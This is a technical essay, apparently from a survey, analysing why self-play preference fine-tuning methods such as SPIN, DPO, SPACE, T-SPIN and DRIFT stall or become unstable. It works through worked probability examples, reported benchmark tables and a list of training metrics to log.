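With enough training, E would eventually appear, and quite suddenly. Its share of samples would reach 1% at a gap of about 23, 50% at 27.6 and 99% at 32. Whether training gets that far depends partly on $\beta$. At a gap of 23, the weighting factor is still 0.09 if $\beta$ is 0.1, but only about 0.00001 if $\beta$ is 0.5, so this pair then has almost no effect on training.

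*P$^2$-DPO* (2026), which studies models that answer questions about images, makes the stronger claim that DPO cannot learn a preferred response that the reference model would never write. It argues that as the response's reference probability goes to zero, its implicit reward goes to infinity and the gradient vanishes. This seems wrong for any response with a probability above zero, which under a softmax is every response. Training starts with the model equal to the reference model, so the implicit reward is zero and the weighting factor is one half, however unlikely the response is. The difficulty comes later, when the factor has shrunk but the response is still rare.

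### Long responses

A probability of one in a trillion is not extreme for text. Suppose E has 100 tokens and the model, having seen E in earlier training, gives each a probability of 0.8, while it gives each token in a typical sample of the same length a probability of 0.5. E is then likelier than that sample by a factor of about $3\times10^{20}$. But E's probability is still only one in 5 billion, because E is a single sequence and there are astronomically many typical samples.

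Raising the probability of each token in E to 0.9 would make E 130,000 times more likely. At $\beta = 0.1$, this alone would cut the loss from 0.693 to 0.27, even if no sample's probability changed. Users would then see E about once in every 38,000 answers.

The gain affects the samples even less if it falls mostly on E's later words and the model still rarely starts a response the way E does. The survey *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) warns more generally that preference optimisation on fixed data may improve the relative ranking of the responses in the data without correcting errors that arise only when the model continues from its own words.

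### Did the rollouts lose likelihood?

Tian and Goel report that adversarial training left the likelihoods of their traffic simulator's rollouts "relatively unchanged". This seems to be in tension with their explanation of why recordings make less informative preferred examples than good rollouts do, where they write that the loss will "suppress the likelihood of the samples overall".

The second statement can't be about total probability. If the recording still has almost none of the probability after a large gain, all the other rollouts together must still have nearly all of it. The probability of the rollouts used as unpreferred examples can fall, but the probability of other rollouts must then rise to compensate.

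It can be about the average log-likelihood. For responses drawn from the reference model,

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[\log \pi(y)] = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[\log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)] - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,\pi).$$

A KL divergence is never negative, so any training that moves the model lowers this average by the distance moved, whether or not the model improves. On this reading, "suppress" describes the direction of the change and "relatively unchanged" describes its size, so the two statements are compatible. A nearly flat curve would mean that the simulator had hardly moved.

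That claim is probably a little too strong. The log-likelihood of a scene sums over the tokens of every road user at every step, so a change large enough to matter could look flat on a graph. Realism and the ranking of rollouts stalled in this experiment, but the rollouts did change, since their displacement error rose by 10%.

Shaikh, Lam and colleagues (2024) make a similar claim about text in *Aligning Language Models with Demonstrated Feedback*. Their method, DITTO, adapts a language model to one person's writing from fewer than ten demonstrations. They argue that comparing samples only with the expert lowers the model's likelihood everywhere except at the demonstrations. This could be literally true only if the demonstrations gained all the lost probability, which would require the model to memorise them. Memorisation is a real danger with so few examples, and to limit overfitting they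 also compare samples from earlier and later versions of the model. These comparisons further lower the likelihood of the earlier samples, so unlike purely adversarial pairs, they rank generated samples against one another, assuming that the model improves as it trains.

### Where the probability goes

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, tracked this missing probability in text models. They ran DPO on 5,000 ranked pairs whose responses came from people or other models, using Pythia and Qwen models of 0.4 to 2.8 billion parameters. Every 25 updates, they measured the log-likelihood of many kinds of response to 500 of the prompts. All the responses they had written or collected became less likely, including the preferred ones. Instead, probability rose for the model's most likely token at each position of the preferred response. The summed log-likelihood of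 these tokens rose from −113 to −63 in eight passes over the data.

"Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning" calls this the squeezing effect, and it follows from the softmax. A gradient step that lowers one token's probability reduces that token's logit and raises each of the others in proportion to its own current probability. Suppose four next tokens have probabilities of 70%, 20%, 9% and 1%, and a step of size 1 pushes down the last. The first token rises to about 80%, while the other three fall to about 14%, 6% and 0.2%.

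| | Favourite | Second | Third | Pushed down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 70% | 20% | 9% | 1% |
| Change in logit | +0.70 | +0.20 | +0.09 | −0.99 |
| After | 80.3% | 13.9% | 5.6% | 0.2% |

The unpreferred token could lose at most one percentage point, so most of the favourite's ten-point gain came from other tokens, which did not need to become less likely. In the softmax over E, A and B, the push on the preferred response prevents this by cancelling the proportional part. In real text, the two responses share a context only until their first different word, and after that the push on the unpreferred response acts alone.

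The squeezing effect is worst when the unpreferred response is already unlikely. SPIN should therefore suffer less from it than DPO trained on other models' text, because SPIN draws the unpreferred response from the model itself. Ren and Sutherland include SPIN among the methods that limit squeezing. But this advantage shrinks during a round. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) describes squeezing growing late in DPO training, as the unpreferred responses become rare. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that read images and text, adds that when a pair is easy to separate, the loss can be small while the gradient on the unpreferred response is still large and noisy. Training can therefore keep changing the model when the loss is low, though the changes no longer have much to do with which response in the pair ranks higher.

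Ren and Sutherland tested their explanation by running SFT on both responses of each pair before DPO, which raised the probability of the unpreferred ones. After four passes of DPO, this model's answers beat those of an ordinary DPO model in 69% of comparisons judged by ChatGPT and 60% of those judged by Claude.

### What the expert's distribution could teach

A good reply to the argument from the softmax is that Chen and colleagues proved that a perfect round of SPIN moves the model towards the expert's whole distribution of responses, and that distribution does order A and B. Suppose the expert, asked about the moon many times, would write E 80% of the time, A 19% and B 1%. With $\lambda = 1$, a perfect round would take A from half as likely as B to 19 times as likely.

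The ordering comes from pairs that the softmax example left out. With many demonstrations for the prompt, A would sometimes be the demonstration and B the sample. This would happen in 11.4% of pairs (0.19 × 0.60), and the reverse would happen in 0.3% (0.01 × 0.30). Adversarial data of this kind therefore includes direct comparisons between A and B, with A preferred 38 times as often as B.

SPIN, however, has only one demonstration per prompt. If that demonstration is E, then in the data for this prompt the expert always writes E and never A or B. The theorem's formula therefore assigns zero probability to both A and B, so it no longer ranks one above the other.

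More demonstrations would solve this only where answers are short enough to recur. If the expert wrote A 19% of the time, A would have an 88% chance of appearing at least once in ten demonstrations. But a real expert would never write the same hundred words twice, so even a thousand demonstrations would probably not contain the model's exact sample. The same kind of answer could recur, such as one that calls the effect an illusion. To learn from that, the model has to treat different strings as similar, which it can do only through the parameters they share.

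### Do shared parameters fill the gap?

In the softmax example each response had its own logit. In a real model, a step that raises E's logit also raises the logits of responses the model represents similarly. Suppose that adding 1 to E's logit also adds 0.4 to A's and 0.2 to B's, and the adversarial step then subtracts 0.5 from both A's and B's. The probabilities of E, A and B go from 0.10, 0.30 and 0.60 to about 0.28, 0.27 and 0.45, and the ratio of A to B improves from 1 to 2 to about 1 to 1.6. The ratio improves only because the model represents A as more similar to E than B is. If B were closer to E in phrasing or length, the ratio would get worse.

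Ren and Sutherland's measurements suggest that this kind of similarity exists but is coarse. SFT on preferred responses at first raised the likelihood of rephrased versions, but it also raised the likelihood of the unpreferred response to the same question and even of an unrelated English sentence. Training on one ChatGPT response also strongly affected other ChatGPT responses, regardless of their meaning. A model that generalises this way from a stronger model's demonstrations may mostly learn the stronger model's style.

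Training on ranked pairs generalised more precisely. During DPO, rephrasings of the preferred response consistently lost less likelihood than rephrasings of the unpreferred one, so the order carried over to new wordings that the model hadn't trained on. Ren and Sutherland didn't run the same probes on pairs of a demonstration and a generated sample, so the evidence for those pairs is indirect, and it is mixed. Li and colleagues' text models came to favour preferred responses on held-out pairs without training on any rejected ones, but the adversarially trained traffic simulator ordered its rollouts barely better than chance.

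According to a theorem in *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (Pan, Cai and colleagues, 2025), a DPO step does not change the probability of a response that never occurs in the comparisons. This would rule out generalisation of this kind. Taken literally, the theorem fails even in the softmax example, where the ranking step lowered the probability of E from 0.10 to 0.09 although E was in no pair. The theorem is better read as ruling out only direct changes to the probabilities of absent responses, not indirect ones.

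Their other results bear more closely on adversarial training. The first step of a SPIN round is, on average, plain SFT, and Pan and colleagues show that DPO stays close to SFT throughout if the preferred responses are fixed and the unpreferred ones always come fresh from the current model. For small $\beta$,

$$\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} \approx \frac{\beta}{2}\,\nabla\Big(\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SFT}} + \frac{\beta}{2} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\Big),$$

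where the second term is a weak pull towards the reference model. They tested this on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that had already had SFT. The preferred response for each prompt was the best of five, as scored by a separate reward model. The table gives length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, averaged over three runs.

| Training | 4,603 prompts from Open Assistant 2 | 41,633 prompts from UltraFeedback |
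|---|---|---|
| None | 12.7% | 12.7% |
| More SFT on the preferred responses | 18.7% | 35.8% |
| DPO against fresh samples | 19.0% | 37.6% |

These models' answers improved a great deal, so a stall isn't inevitable when the preferred responses come from outside the model. But nearly all of the improvement came from SFT on the preferred responses. Contrasting them with generated samples added 0.3 points on one dataset and 1.8 on the other. The preferred responses had also won a ranking, so the experiment doesn't show how well unranked demonstrations would work.

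Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, looked at which half of the DPO loss moves the generated text. They took the fully trained model's answers to held-out prompts as endpoints. Then they went back to earlier checkpoints and asked whether a step on each half of the loss would have made those answers likelier. Their score is the inner product of two gradients,

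$$\delta = \nabla\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{end}}^{\top}\,\nabla\mathcal{L},$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{end}}$ is the SFT loss on the endpoints and $\mathcal{L}$ is the half that raises preferred responses or the half that lowers unpreferred ones. A positive score means that the step moves the model towards what it will eventually write.

On prompts like those in training, the preferred half had most of the effect, and the unpreferred half had no clear effect. On helpfulness prompts from a different dataset, the preferred half had the larger effect at first, but the unpreferred half had the larger effect later in training. This fits Pan and colleagues' finding that the preferred responses matter most, but it also suggests that the unpreferred ones help the model generalise to unfamiliar prompts. The data were ranked pairs, but the endpoints are only the model's final state, so the scores don't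 show whether it became better at telling the two responses in a pair apart.

Distance from the model does seem to matter. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) proves, under simplifying assumptions, that DPO with fresh samples needs less data than DPO on a fixed set. When Pan and colleagues replaced a tenth of their UltraFeedback data with pairs that included the model's own responses, the win rate rose from 34.5% to 39.4%. When the preferred responses were poor, it rose only from 25.8% to 27.7%, so including the model's own text didn't make up for weak examples.

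Drawing new samples can also help a model improve again after training has levelled off. Chen and colleagues found that most of the gain in SPIN's first round came in the first two passes over the data. Further passes over the same data never reached the score of a second round, which used new samples.

### What to log

A stall can't be detected from the loss or the margin, because both improve during one. Ren and Sutherland track a fixed set of responses throughout training, which is a good practice to follow. Most of the useful measurements take little compute once the set exists.

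| What to log | Sign of a stall |
|---|---|
| Grades for fresh samples at each checkpoint, from a judge that training doesn't use | No change while the loss falls |
| Log-probabilities of the demonstration and the generated sample, separately | The demonstration gains a lot but remains very unlikely |
| Average log-likelihood of reference-model samples kept out of training | No fall, so the model has hardly moved |
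| Log-ratio of a better sample to a worse one, and of their rephrasings | The same as before training |
| The demonstration's gains at each token position | Almost all after the opening words |
| Probability of the model's favourite token at each position | A steep rise, which indicates squeezing |
| Weighting factors across the pairs | Near zero while the samples are still poor |

The grades have to come from fresh samples, since the model may no longer produce the old ones. Computing the log-ratio requires pairs that someone has ranked, but a few hundred should be enough, and they can stay out of the training data. The log-ratio's change since the start of training matters more than its sign, because the model may have ordered many of the pairs correctly before training began.

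Reading the measurements together helps identify the cause. If the average log-likelihood of the reference samples has hardly fallen, the demonstrations are probably too far from anything the model writes. If it has fallen but the log-ratios haven't moved, the model is changing without learning which of its answers are better. While the weighting factors are well above zero, a distant demonstration may still affect the generated samples, as E would at a gap of 23. Once they are close to zero, more passes over the same pairs are unlikely to help.

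## What happens when generated responses come to resemble the demonstrations?

Training on a demonstration that the model almost never writes can leave its samples unchanged. Self-play can also stall as the samples come to resemble the demonstrations, because SPIN's training signal fades. Chen and colleagues treat this as the natural end of training, because a model that matches the expert has nothing left to learn from it. *SPACE* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) and *Triplets Better Than Pairs* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) call it a flaw that makes training unstable. These two papers share most of their authors.

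### Identical responses and identical distributions

Suppose the model has learned to write E word for word. Both responses in the pair are then E, and SPIN's loss is

$$\ell\left(\lambda\log\frac{\pi(E\mid x)}{\pi_t(E\mid x)} - \lambda\log\frac{\pi(E\mid x)}{\pi_t(E\mid x)}\right) = \ell(0) = \log 2.$$

When the two responses in a pair are identical, their terms cancel whatever the model's parameters are, so the gradient is zero and the pair leaves the model unchanged. Any instability in training must therefore come from pairs whose responses differ. Both papers instead argue from the identical case that every model becomes optimal and training can therefore end anywhere.

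Nearly all pairs do differ when answers are long, even if the model has matched the expert's distribution. At the start of a round, the expected gradient is then

$$-\frac{\lambda}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x) - \nabla\log\pi(y'\mid x)\big] = 0,$$

because $y$ and $y'$ come from the same distribution. The loss isn't flat here, though. If the model moves a short way from $\pi_t$, the average loss rises to about

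$$\log 2 + \frac{\lambda^2}{4}\,\mathrm{Var}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_t(y\mid x)}\right],$$

so training on enough pairs would pull the model back. With the logistic loss, matching the expert is the only minimum.

*SPACE* reaches a different conclusion partly because it writes SPIN's loss differently. It subtracts two losses, $\ell(\hat r(y)) - \ell(\hat r(y'))$, whereas Chen and colleagues apply $\ell$ to the difference between the rewards. *SPACE*'s version averages to zero for every model once the distributions match, but it isn't the loss that SPIN minimises.

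In practice, each prompt has only one demonstration, which makes the gradient noisy. Suppose the expert and the model both give the moon question a short answer half the time and a long one half the time. If the demonstration happens to be short and the model's sample long, training favours the short answer even though the expert gives both equally often. These errors partly cancel over many prompts, but the demonstration for this prompt stays the same in every round, so repeated rounds can push a model that already matches the expert towards memorising one answer.

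### Convergence or a plateau?

The loss at the start of a round is always log 2, so it can't show whether a model has converged. A better test is whether a round of training can bring the loss below log 2 on held-out prompts. If it can, demonstrations and samples still differ in some way that generalises. Otherwise, the model may have converged, or this kind of training may be unable to find the remaining differences. A separate discriminator or a human judge could help distinguish these two cases.

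The demonstrations' implicit rewards offer another test. Averaged over the expert's responses,

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_E}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_t(y\mid x)}\right] = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_E\,\|\,\pi_t) - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_E\,\|\,\pi).$$

A positive average reward for the demonstrations means the round moved the model closer to the expert in forward KL, and a negative one means it moved the model away. Wang, Chen and colleagues found that the demonstrations' rewards fell during SPIN's first round, but the margin still grew because the samples' rewards fell faster. A fall in the probability of preferred responses while the margin grows is called likelihood displacement. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Team-Based Self-Play With Dual Adaptive Weighting for Fine-Tuning LLMs*, observed the same decline in the fourth round, with rewards that stayed negative. These were the demonstrations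 used in training, where memorisation should have raised the average, so the models were probably not converging on the expert in forward KL.

One possible cause is overshooting. Under Chen and colleagues' formula, each perfect round multiplies the model's error, $\log(\pi_E/\pi_t)$, by $1-1/\lambda$, apart from a constant. At $\lambda = 0.1$, the error becomes nine times as large and changes sign. If the expert gives two answers equally often and the model gives them 60% and 40% of the time, one such round changes the model's frequencies to about 2.5% and 97.5%. Perfect rounds converge only if $\lambda$ is above one half. Real training stops well short of a perfect round, which limits the overshoot, but the formula shows that self-play can become unstable even without a vanishing signal.

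The published scores are less direct evidence, since benchmarks don't measure how closely a model resembles the expert. The table gives average scores for SPIN models, all trained on 50,000 UltraChat demonstrations. The task sets differ between rows, so only scores within a row can be compared.

| Starting model | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
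| Zephyr 7B (Wang, Sun and colleagues) | 38.56 | 40.07 | 39.84 | 41.14 | 40.92 | 40.62 |
| Mistral 7B (Wang, Chen and colleagues) | 48.42 | 48.51 | 47.82 | 49.33 | 48.61 | 48.57 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B (Li, Zhou and colleagues) | 56.28 | 57.13 | 57.26 | 57.47 | 57.61 | – |
| Llama 3.1 8B (Li, Zhou and colleagues) | 63.93 | 64.82 | 64.73 | 64.80 | 64.88 | – |

The Qwen and Llama models levelled off without getting worse. The Zephyr and Mistral models peaked in the third round and then declined, though only by 0.5 and 0.8 points. The average understates the Zephyr model's decline, because its score on IFEval, a test of following instructions, kept rising. Its average on the other nine tasks fell from 44.1 after the third round to 42.6 after the fifth, which looks more like damage than convergence, since the starting model averaged 42.5.

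But both of these models also scored lower in the second round and recovered in the third. A vanishing signal probably doesn't explain such an early drop, because the samples should still have been easy to tell from the demonstrations. Overshooting, noise and likelihood displacement all seem more plausible. The tables give one score per round with no margins of error, so some of the movement may also be chance.

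The plateaus don't establish convergence either. On the Llama model, Li, Zhou and colleagues' own method, TPAW, reached 66.14 with the same demonstrations, so more improvement was possible from them than SPIN achieved. Scores can also level off without any demonstrations. In *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity*, Yu, Mou and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on its own selected answers to mathematics problems. Its score rose from 45.3 to 50.6 by the third round, then rose only slightly or fell. They suggest that errors in the model's answers had accumulated, but they didn't test SPIN or any of the repairs described below.

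### SPACE

SPACE keeps SPIN's rounds of sampling and training but changes the loss so that it depends on each response's reward separately. It uses noise-contrastive estimation, which learns a distribution by training a classifier to tell its samples from those of a known "noise" distribution. Here, the noise distribution is the model from the previous round. SPACE treats $r(u) = \log[\pi(u\mid x)/\pi_t(u\mid x)]$ as the classifier's logit for whether a response $u$ is a demonstration, and trains the model to classify each response correctly.

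With one sample per demonstration, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SPACE}} = \mathbb{E}\big[\log(1+e^{-r(y)}) + \log(1+e^{r(y')})\big].$$

The table compares this with SPIN's loss at $\lambda = 1$.

| $r$ of the demonstration | $r$ of the sample | SPIN loss | SPACE loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.693 | 1.386 |
| +1 | −1 | 0.127 | 0.627 |
| −1 | −3 | 0.127 | 1.362 |

SPIN's loss is the same in the last two rows because the gap between the responses is the same. SPACE's loss hardly improves if the demonstration becomes less likely. In the experiments, the demonstrations' rewards rose under SPACE.

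If the sample and the demonstration are identical, the loss is smallest at $r = 0$, so minimizing it keeps the response's probability unchanged. This makes training more stable but provides no signal for improving the model. Wang, Chen and colleagues prove that SPACE's loss is lowest when the model matches the expert, and that the model stays there once it does. SPIN has the same guarantees at $\lambda = 1$, under similarly ideal conditions. SPACE's theoretical advantage is that it has no $\lambda$ that could be set too low.

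On Mistral 7B, SPACE raised the average score over ten tasks from 48.42 to 50.18 after one round and 52.43 after five, while SPIN never exceeded 49.33. SPACE also raised the score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 37.68 to 46.02. Its average was already 1.67 points ahead of SPIN's after the first round, when the samples still came from the starting model, so most of that early lead can't have come from fixing a vanishing signal. A better explanation is that SPACE stops the demonstrations from losing probability. The comparison may also have put SPIN at a disadvantage, because Chen and colleagues designed it for models that had been through SFT, and this Mistral model had not.

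Drawing more samples gave little lasting benefit. With three samples per demonstration, the average after one round was 51.25 instead of 50.18, but after three rounds both versions scored 51.83. The extra samples raised the time per round from about 4 hours to 11 on eight H100 processors.

TPAW is also designed to keep demonstrations likely. When a demonstration's reward is zero or negative, TPAW multiplies that reward by six inside the loss, which strengthens the training signal to raise the demonstration's probability. It also trains against samples from the last three models, using each model as a reference and giving more weight to whichever comparison currently has the smallest margin. With this reweighting, the demonstrations' rewards rose and settled above zero. On GSM8K, training a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on the benchmark's training problems raised accuracy from 51.25% to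 56.94% over four rounds, compared with 54.59% for SPIN.

Neither SPACE nor TPAW adds graded information about A and B. TPAW's weights come from the model's own rewards, so they can't correct the model when it ranks the answers wrongly.

### T-SPIN

Wang, Sun and colleagues' method, T-SPIN, adds a comparison that doesn't disappear as the samples approach the demonstrations. Before training, the initial model writes a response $y_0$ to each prompt, and these responses stay fixed. In each round, the current model writes a new sample $y'$, and training minimises

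$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\ell\big(\alpha\log\pi(y\mid x) - \alpha\log\pi(y'\mid x)\big) + \beta\,\ell\big(\alpha\log\pi(y'\mid x) - \alpha\log\pi(y_0\mid x)\big)\Big].$$

The first term favours the demonstration $y$ over the new sample $y'$. The second, called the historical advantage, favours $y'$ over the initial sample $y_0$. Wang, Sun and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 1 and $\beta$ to 0.1, but left out the second term in the first round because both samples then come from the same model. If $y'$ later matches $y$, the first term is constant, but the second still raises $y$ relative to $y_0$.

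T-SPIN also drops the reference model, so it compares likelihoods directly. Wang, Sun and colleagues dropped it because, in SPIN's second round, nearly half of the demonstrations had a higher reward than the sample but a lower likelihood, which they see as a mismatch between what training rewards and what the model generates. This finding doesn't show that SPIN had failed. Even a model that matched the expert exactly would assign the demonstration a higher likelihood than its own fresh sample in only about half the pairs, since both would come from the same distribution.

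Removing the reference model also has drawbacks. In the earlier example, where every token has a probability of 0.8, a 50-token demonstration starts at a margin of −7.8 against a 15-token sample, so its weighting factor is almost 1. If the lengths are swapped, the factor is about 0.0004 and the pair has almost no effect. T-SPIN therefore learns most from long demonstrations paired with short samples, regardless of which answers need the most correction.

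The expert's distribution also no longer minimizes the loss in general. Suppose the expert and the model both give one answer 90% of the time and another 10% of the time. The first term of the loss is lowest when the two answers are equally likely, so it pushes the model away from the expert. The second term would offset this only by coincidence. T-SPIN may keep changing the model when SPIN would stop, but those changes won't necessarily bring it closer to the expert.

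Still, it performed well in the experiment. The table gives averages over ten tasks for Zephyr 7B, which started at 38.56.

| Method | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPIN | 40.07 | 39.84 | 41.14 | 40.92 | 40.62 |
| T-SPIN without the historical advantage | 39.75 | 39.45 | 41.63 | 41.64 | 41.79 |
| T-SPIN | 39.75 | 42.56 | 42.79 | 43.23 | 43.47 |

By the fifth round, the historical advantage added about 1.7 points, more than the 1.2 that separated SPIN from the version without it. But it helped most in the second round, which was again too early for a vanishing signal to be the likely reason. GSM8K and IFEval account for about 4.3 of the 4.9 points that T-SPIN gained overall. The starting model scored only 2.76% on IFEval, which is so low for a fine-tuned chat model that T-SPIN may mainly have corrected the format of its answers.

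The comparison between $y'$ and $y_0$ ranks generated samples without grading them. It uses the order in which the models wrote them, on the assumption that later samples are better. That assumption is often wrong for individual answers. If the initial model happened to write A and the current model wrote B, T-SPIN would train the model to prefer B, the false answer. The assumption could also be wrong on average if a bad round has left the model worse than the initial one.

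### DRIFT

Parts of a sample can resemble the demonstration long before the whole sample matches it. In *DRIFT*, Liao, Song and Lu argue that SPIN wastes effort on the parts the model already gets right. DRIFT (difference-aware reinforcement through iterative fine-tuning) finds the longest sequence of tokens that appears in the same order in the sample and the demonstration, with gaps allowed, and removes it from the comparison. If the demonstration includes "the moon only looks bigger" and the sample "the moon really looks bigger", just "only" and "really" remain.

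The shared opening already has no effect on SPIN's loss, since the probability of "the moon" is the same in both responses and cancels. After the first difference, the same words follow different contexts, so their probabilities no longer cancel. SPIN therefore lowers the probability of "looks bigger" after "really", though nothing is wrong with those words. DRIFT avoids this by applying SPIN's loss only to the remaining tokens, $\tilde y$ and $\tilde y'$.

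It then adds an occurrence loss, which rewards the model for giving the demonstration's words a high probability somewhere in its own answer:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{occ}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{v\in y}\log\max_j \pi(v\mid x, y'_1,\dots,y'_{j-1})\right],$$

where the sum counts each distinct token $v$ of the demonstration once. If the two responses are identical, the masked loss has nothing left to compare, but the occurrence loss still makes the model more confident in the words it has just written.

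Liao and colleagues trained models on 82,000 demonstrations from five summarisation datasets in Chinese and English. They measured ROUGE-1, which counts the words a summary shares with a reference. With Qwen2.5 3B, SFT scored 44.00 and DRIFT scored 47.29, 48.35, 48.60 and 48.74 over four rounds. SPIN reached about 46.1 and appears to have fallen to 44.86 in the fourth round. With Llama 3.1 8B, DRIFT raised the score from 45.15 after SFT to 55.04. Further passes over the first round's samples left the Qwen model between 47.29 and 47.45, so it needed new samples to keep improving.

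The occurrence loss and masking both helped DRIFT. After one round on Qwen, its ROUGE score was 46.99 without the occurrence loss and 46.49 without masking. But ROUGE is biased towards DRIFT because the occurrence loss directly encourages the words that ROUGE counts. A summary can also share most of its words with the reference and still get an important fact wrong.

DRIFT grades samples in a rough way, because training pushes down fewer tokens in a sample that shares more wording with the demonstration. This grading depends entirely on the demonstration and measures similarity of wording, not quality. If the false answer, B, were phrased more like E than A was, DRIFT would push down fewer of B's tokens than of A's.

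### SWIFT

*Token-Level Self-Play with Importance-Aware Guidance for Large Language Models* (Le, Tran and colleagues, 2025) addresses a similar problem. As a model improves, its samples contain more good tokens, but SPIN still treats every token of a sample alike. The paper's method, SWIFT, uses a stronger teacher model to estimate a weight for each token. In A, suitable weights would be low for the words that call the effect an illusion and high for those that present a disputed explanation as settled. In B, they would be high for the claim that air magnifies the moon.

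SWIFT therefore uses the teacher to add graded information that the demonstrations don't contain. Le and colleagues report that it consistently outperforms existing alignment methods and conventional distillation, in which a smaller model learns to copy a larger one's token probabilities. Because the teacher contributes its own knowledge, those results don't show that self-play alone can overcome a late stall. A developer with access to such a teacher could also have it rank the model's samples directly.

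## Can a model that tells expert from generated text also tell which generated text is better?

SWIFT needs a stronger teacher to judge which parts of a sample are good. A discriminator might supply some of that information without a teacher, because it scores every response and a developer can compare any two responses by their scores. RARO's critic ranked answers usefully in mathematics, but results on other tasks range from fairly good to worse than chance.

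### Separating sources and ranking samples

A discriminator can separate demonstrations from generated samples by any feature that differs between them, but to rank the samples, it needs a feature that varies among them and correlates with their quality. Suppose experts tend to write longer answers than the model. Length then helps identify the expert answers, but a discriminator that relies on it will score a padded version of B, the false answer, above a short version of A. This is a spurious correlation, because length predicts whether an expert wrote the answer but doesn't make the answer better.

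A simple model shows how far apart the two abilities can be. Suppose each response has a style and a quality, which vary independently with a standard deviation of 1. The expert's responses average 2 points higher on style and half a point higher on quality. If both are normally distributed, the best possible discriminator scores a response by

$$2 \times \text{style} + 0.5 \times \text{quality},$$

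plus a constant. The usual measure of separation is the AUC (area under the curve), the chance that a random demonstration scores higher than a random generated sample. Guessing gives 0.5.

| | Sources differ in style and quality | Sources differ only in quality |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.93 | 0.64 |
| Chance of ranking two generated samples correctly | 58% | 100% |
| Chance that the top-scoring of 16 samples beats a random other one | 63% | 100% |

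Removing the difference in style makes the discriminator much worse at separating the sources but perfect at ranking samples by quality. A high AUC is therefore weak evidence of good ranking. The first column is also a fairly favorable case for the discriminator, because style there is unrelated to quality. If the better samples were less like the expert's in style, the ranking could be worse than chance.

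### Ranking driving by smoothness

Tian and Goel ran into this problem with their traffic simulator, which generates motion rather than text. Separately from their main comparison, they trained a discriminator to tell recorded driving from the simulator's rollouts, and it classified 83% of the evaluation examples correctly. When they used it to rank pairs of rollouts, it tended to score smooth paths higher than zigzag ones, even when the smooth rollout included behaviour no human driver would show, such as getting stuck on the road.

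They illustrate this with two rollouts. The discriminator gave the first a 0.19 probability of being the preferred kind, although its road users behave much like people apart from their jagged paths. It gave the second 0.88, although the behaviour is less human-like, with smooth paths.

The cause seems to be that real vehicles can't change direction abruptly, while the simulator doesn't enforce the same physical limits, so smoothness makes a recording easy to recognise. Smoothness does matter to realism, since a real car wouldn't zigzag, but the discriminator gave it too much weight. Tian and Goel's own distance measure weighted collisions ten times as heavily as control effort, the feature closest to smoothness.

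They don't report how often the discriminator ranked a pair wrongly, and they presumably picked these two rollouts because the error was clear. The test shows that a fairly accurate discriminator can rank badly, but not how often this happens. They could have measured this by running the discriminator on the pairs they had already ranked by distance, as they did with the adversarially trained simulator.

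Discriminators for text can fail in a similar way. When Damani and colleagues trained a model to fix bugs using a discriminator without a correctness check, the model learned to make small edits but did not fix more bugs. They suggest that the style of an edit is easier to learn because it is visible in the demonstrations, while correctness is only implicit. A discriminator can detect how small an edit is by comparing the program before and after, but to recognise a correct repair it would have to work out what the program does. In their story-writing experiment, training on the discriminator alone also kept the stories human-like in style, but their quality was lower.

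### Contrasting two versions of the same model

Sun and van der Schaar tried to remove source cues by changing what the discriminator compares. Their demonstrations came from GPT-4, which differs from a small model in many ways that don't affect quality, such as verb choice and answer format. They expected a discriminator to learn these differences instead of the qualities that alignment is supposed to teach.

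So they fine-tuned the small model on the demonstrations, then trained the discriminator to tell the fine-tuned model's samples from the initial model's, leaving the demonstrations themselves out of its training data. Since the fine-tuned model started as a copy of the initial one, most of the differences between them should be things it learned in fine-tuning.

They compared this discriminator with two trained directly on the demonstrations, and with an ordinary reward model trained on human preferences. The prompts and preferences came from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset on helpful and harmless responses. For each prompt, they sampled several responses from the SFT model and kept the one that the discriminator or reward model scored highest (best-of-N sampling). They then used a separate public reward model to judge whether this response was better than the SFT model's default response,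 generated without random sampling. The table shows how often the selected response was better, for GPT-2 on the harmlessness task.

| What the reward model learned to separate | Best of 2 | Best of 10 | Best of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT samples from initial samples | 59.4% | 75.2% | 80.5% |
| Demonstrations from initial samples | 40.1% | 31.1% | 19.3% |
| Demonstrations from SFT samples | 39.9% | 28.4% | 16.7% |
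| Human-preferred responses from rejected ones | 56.5% | 71.0% | 73.5% |

The two discriminators trained directly on demonstrations did worse when they had more responses to choose from. If their scores had been uninformative, the choice would have been random and the number of responses wouldn't have mattered, so they must have systematically given higher scores to responses that the judge considered more harmful.

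Separating demonstrations from SFT samples gave the worst results, which fits Sun and van der Schaar's explanation. Fine-tuning brings the model closer to GPT-4 in quality, so other features of GPT-4's writing account for more of the remaining difference. In the simple model above, the gap in quality would shrink while the gap in style stayed at 2.

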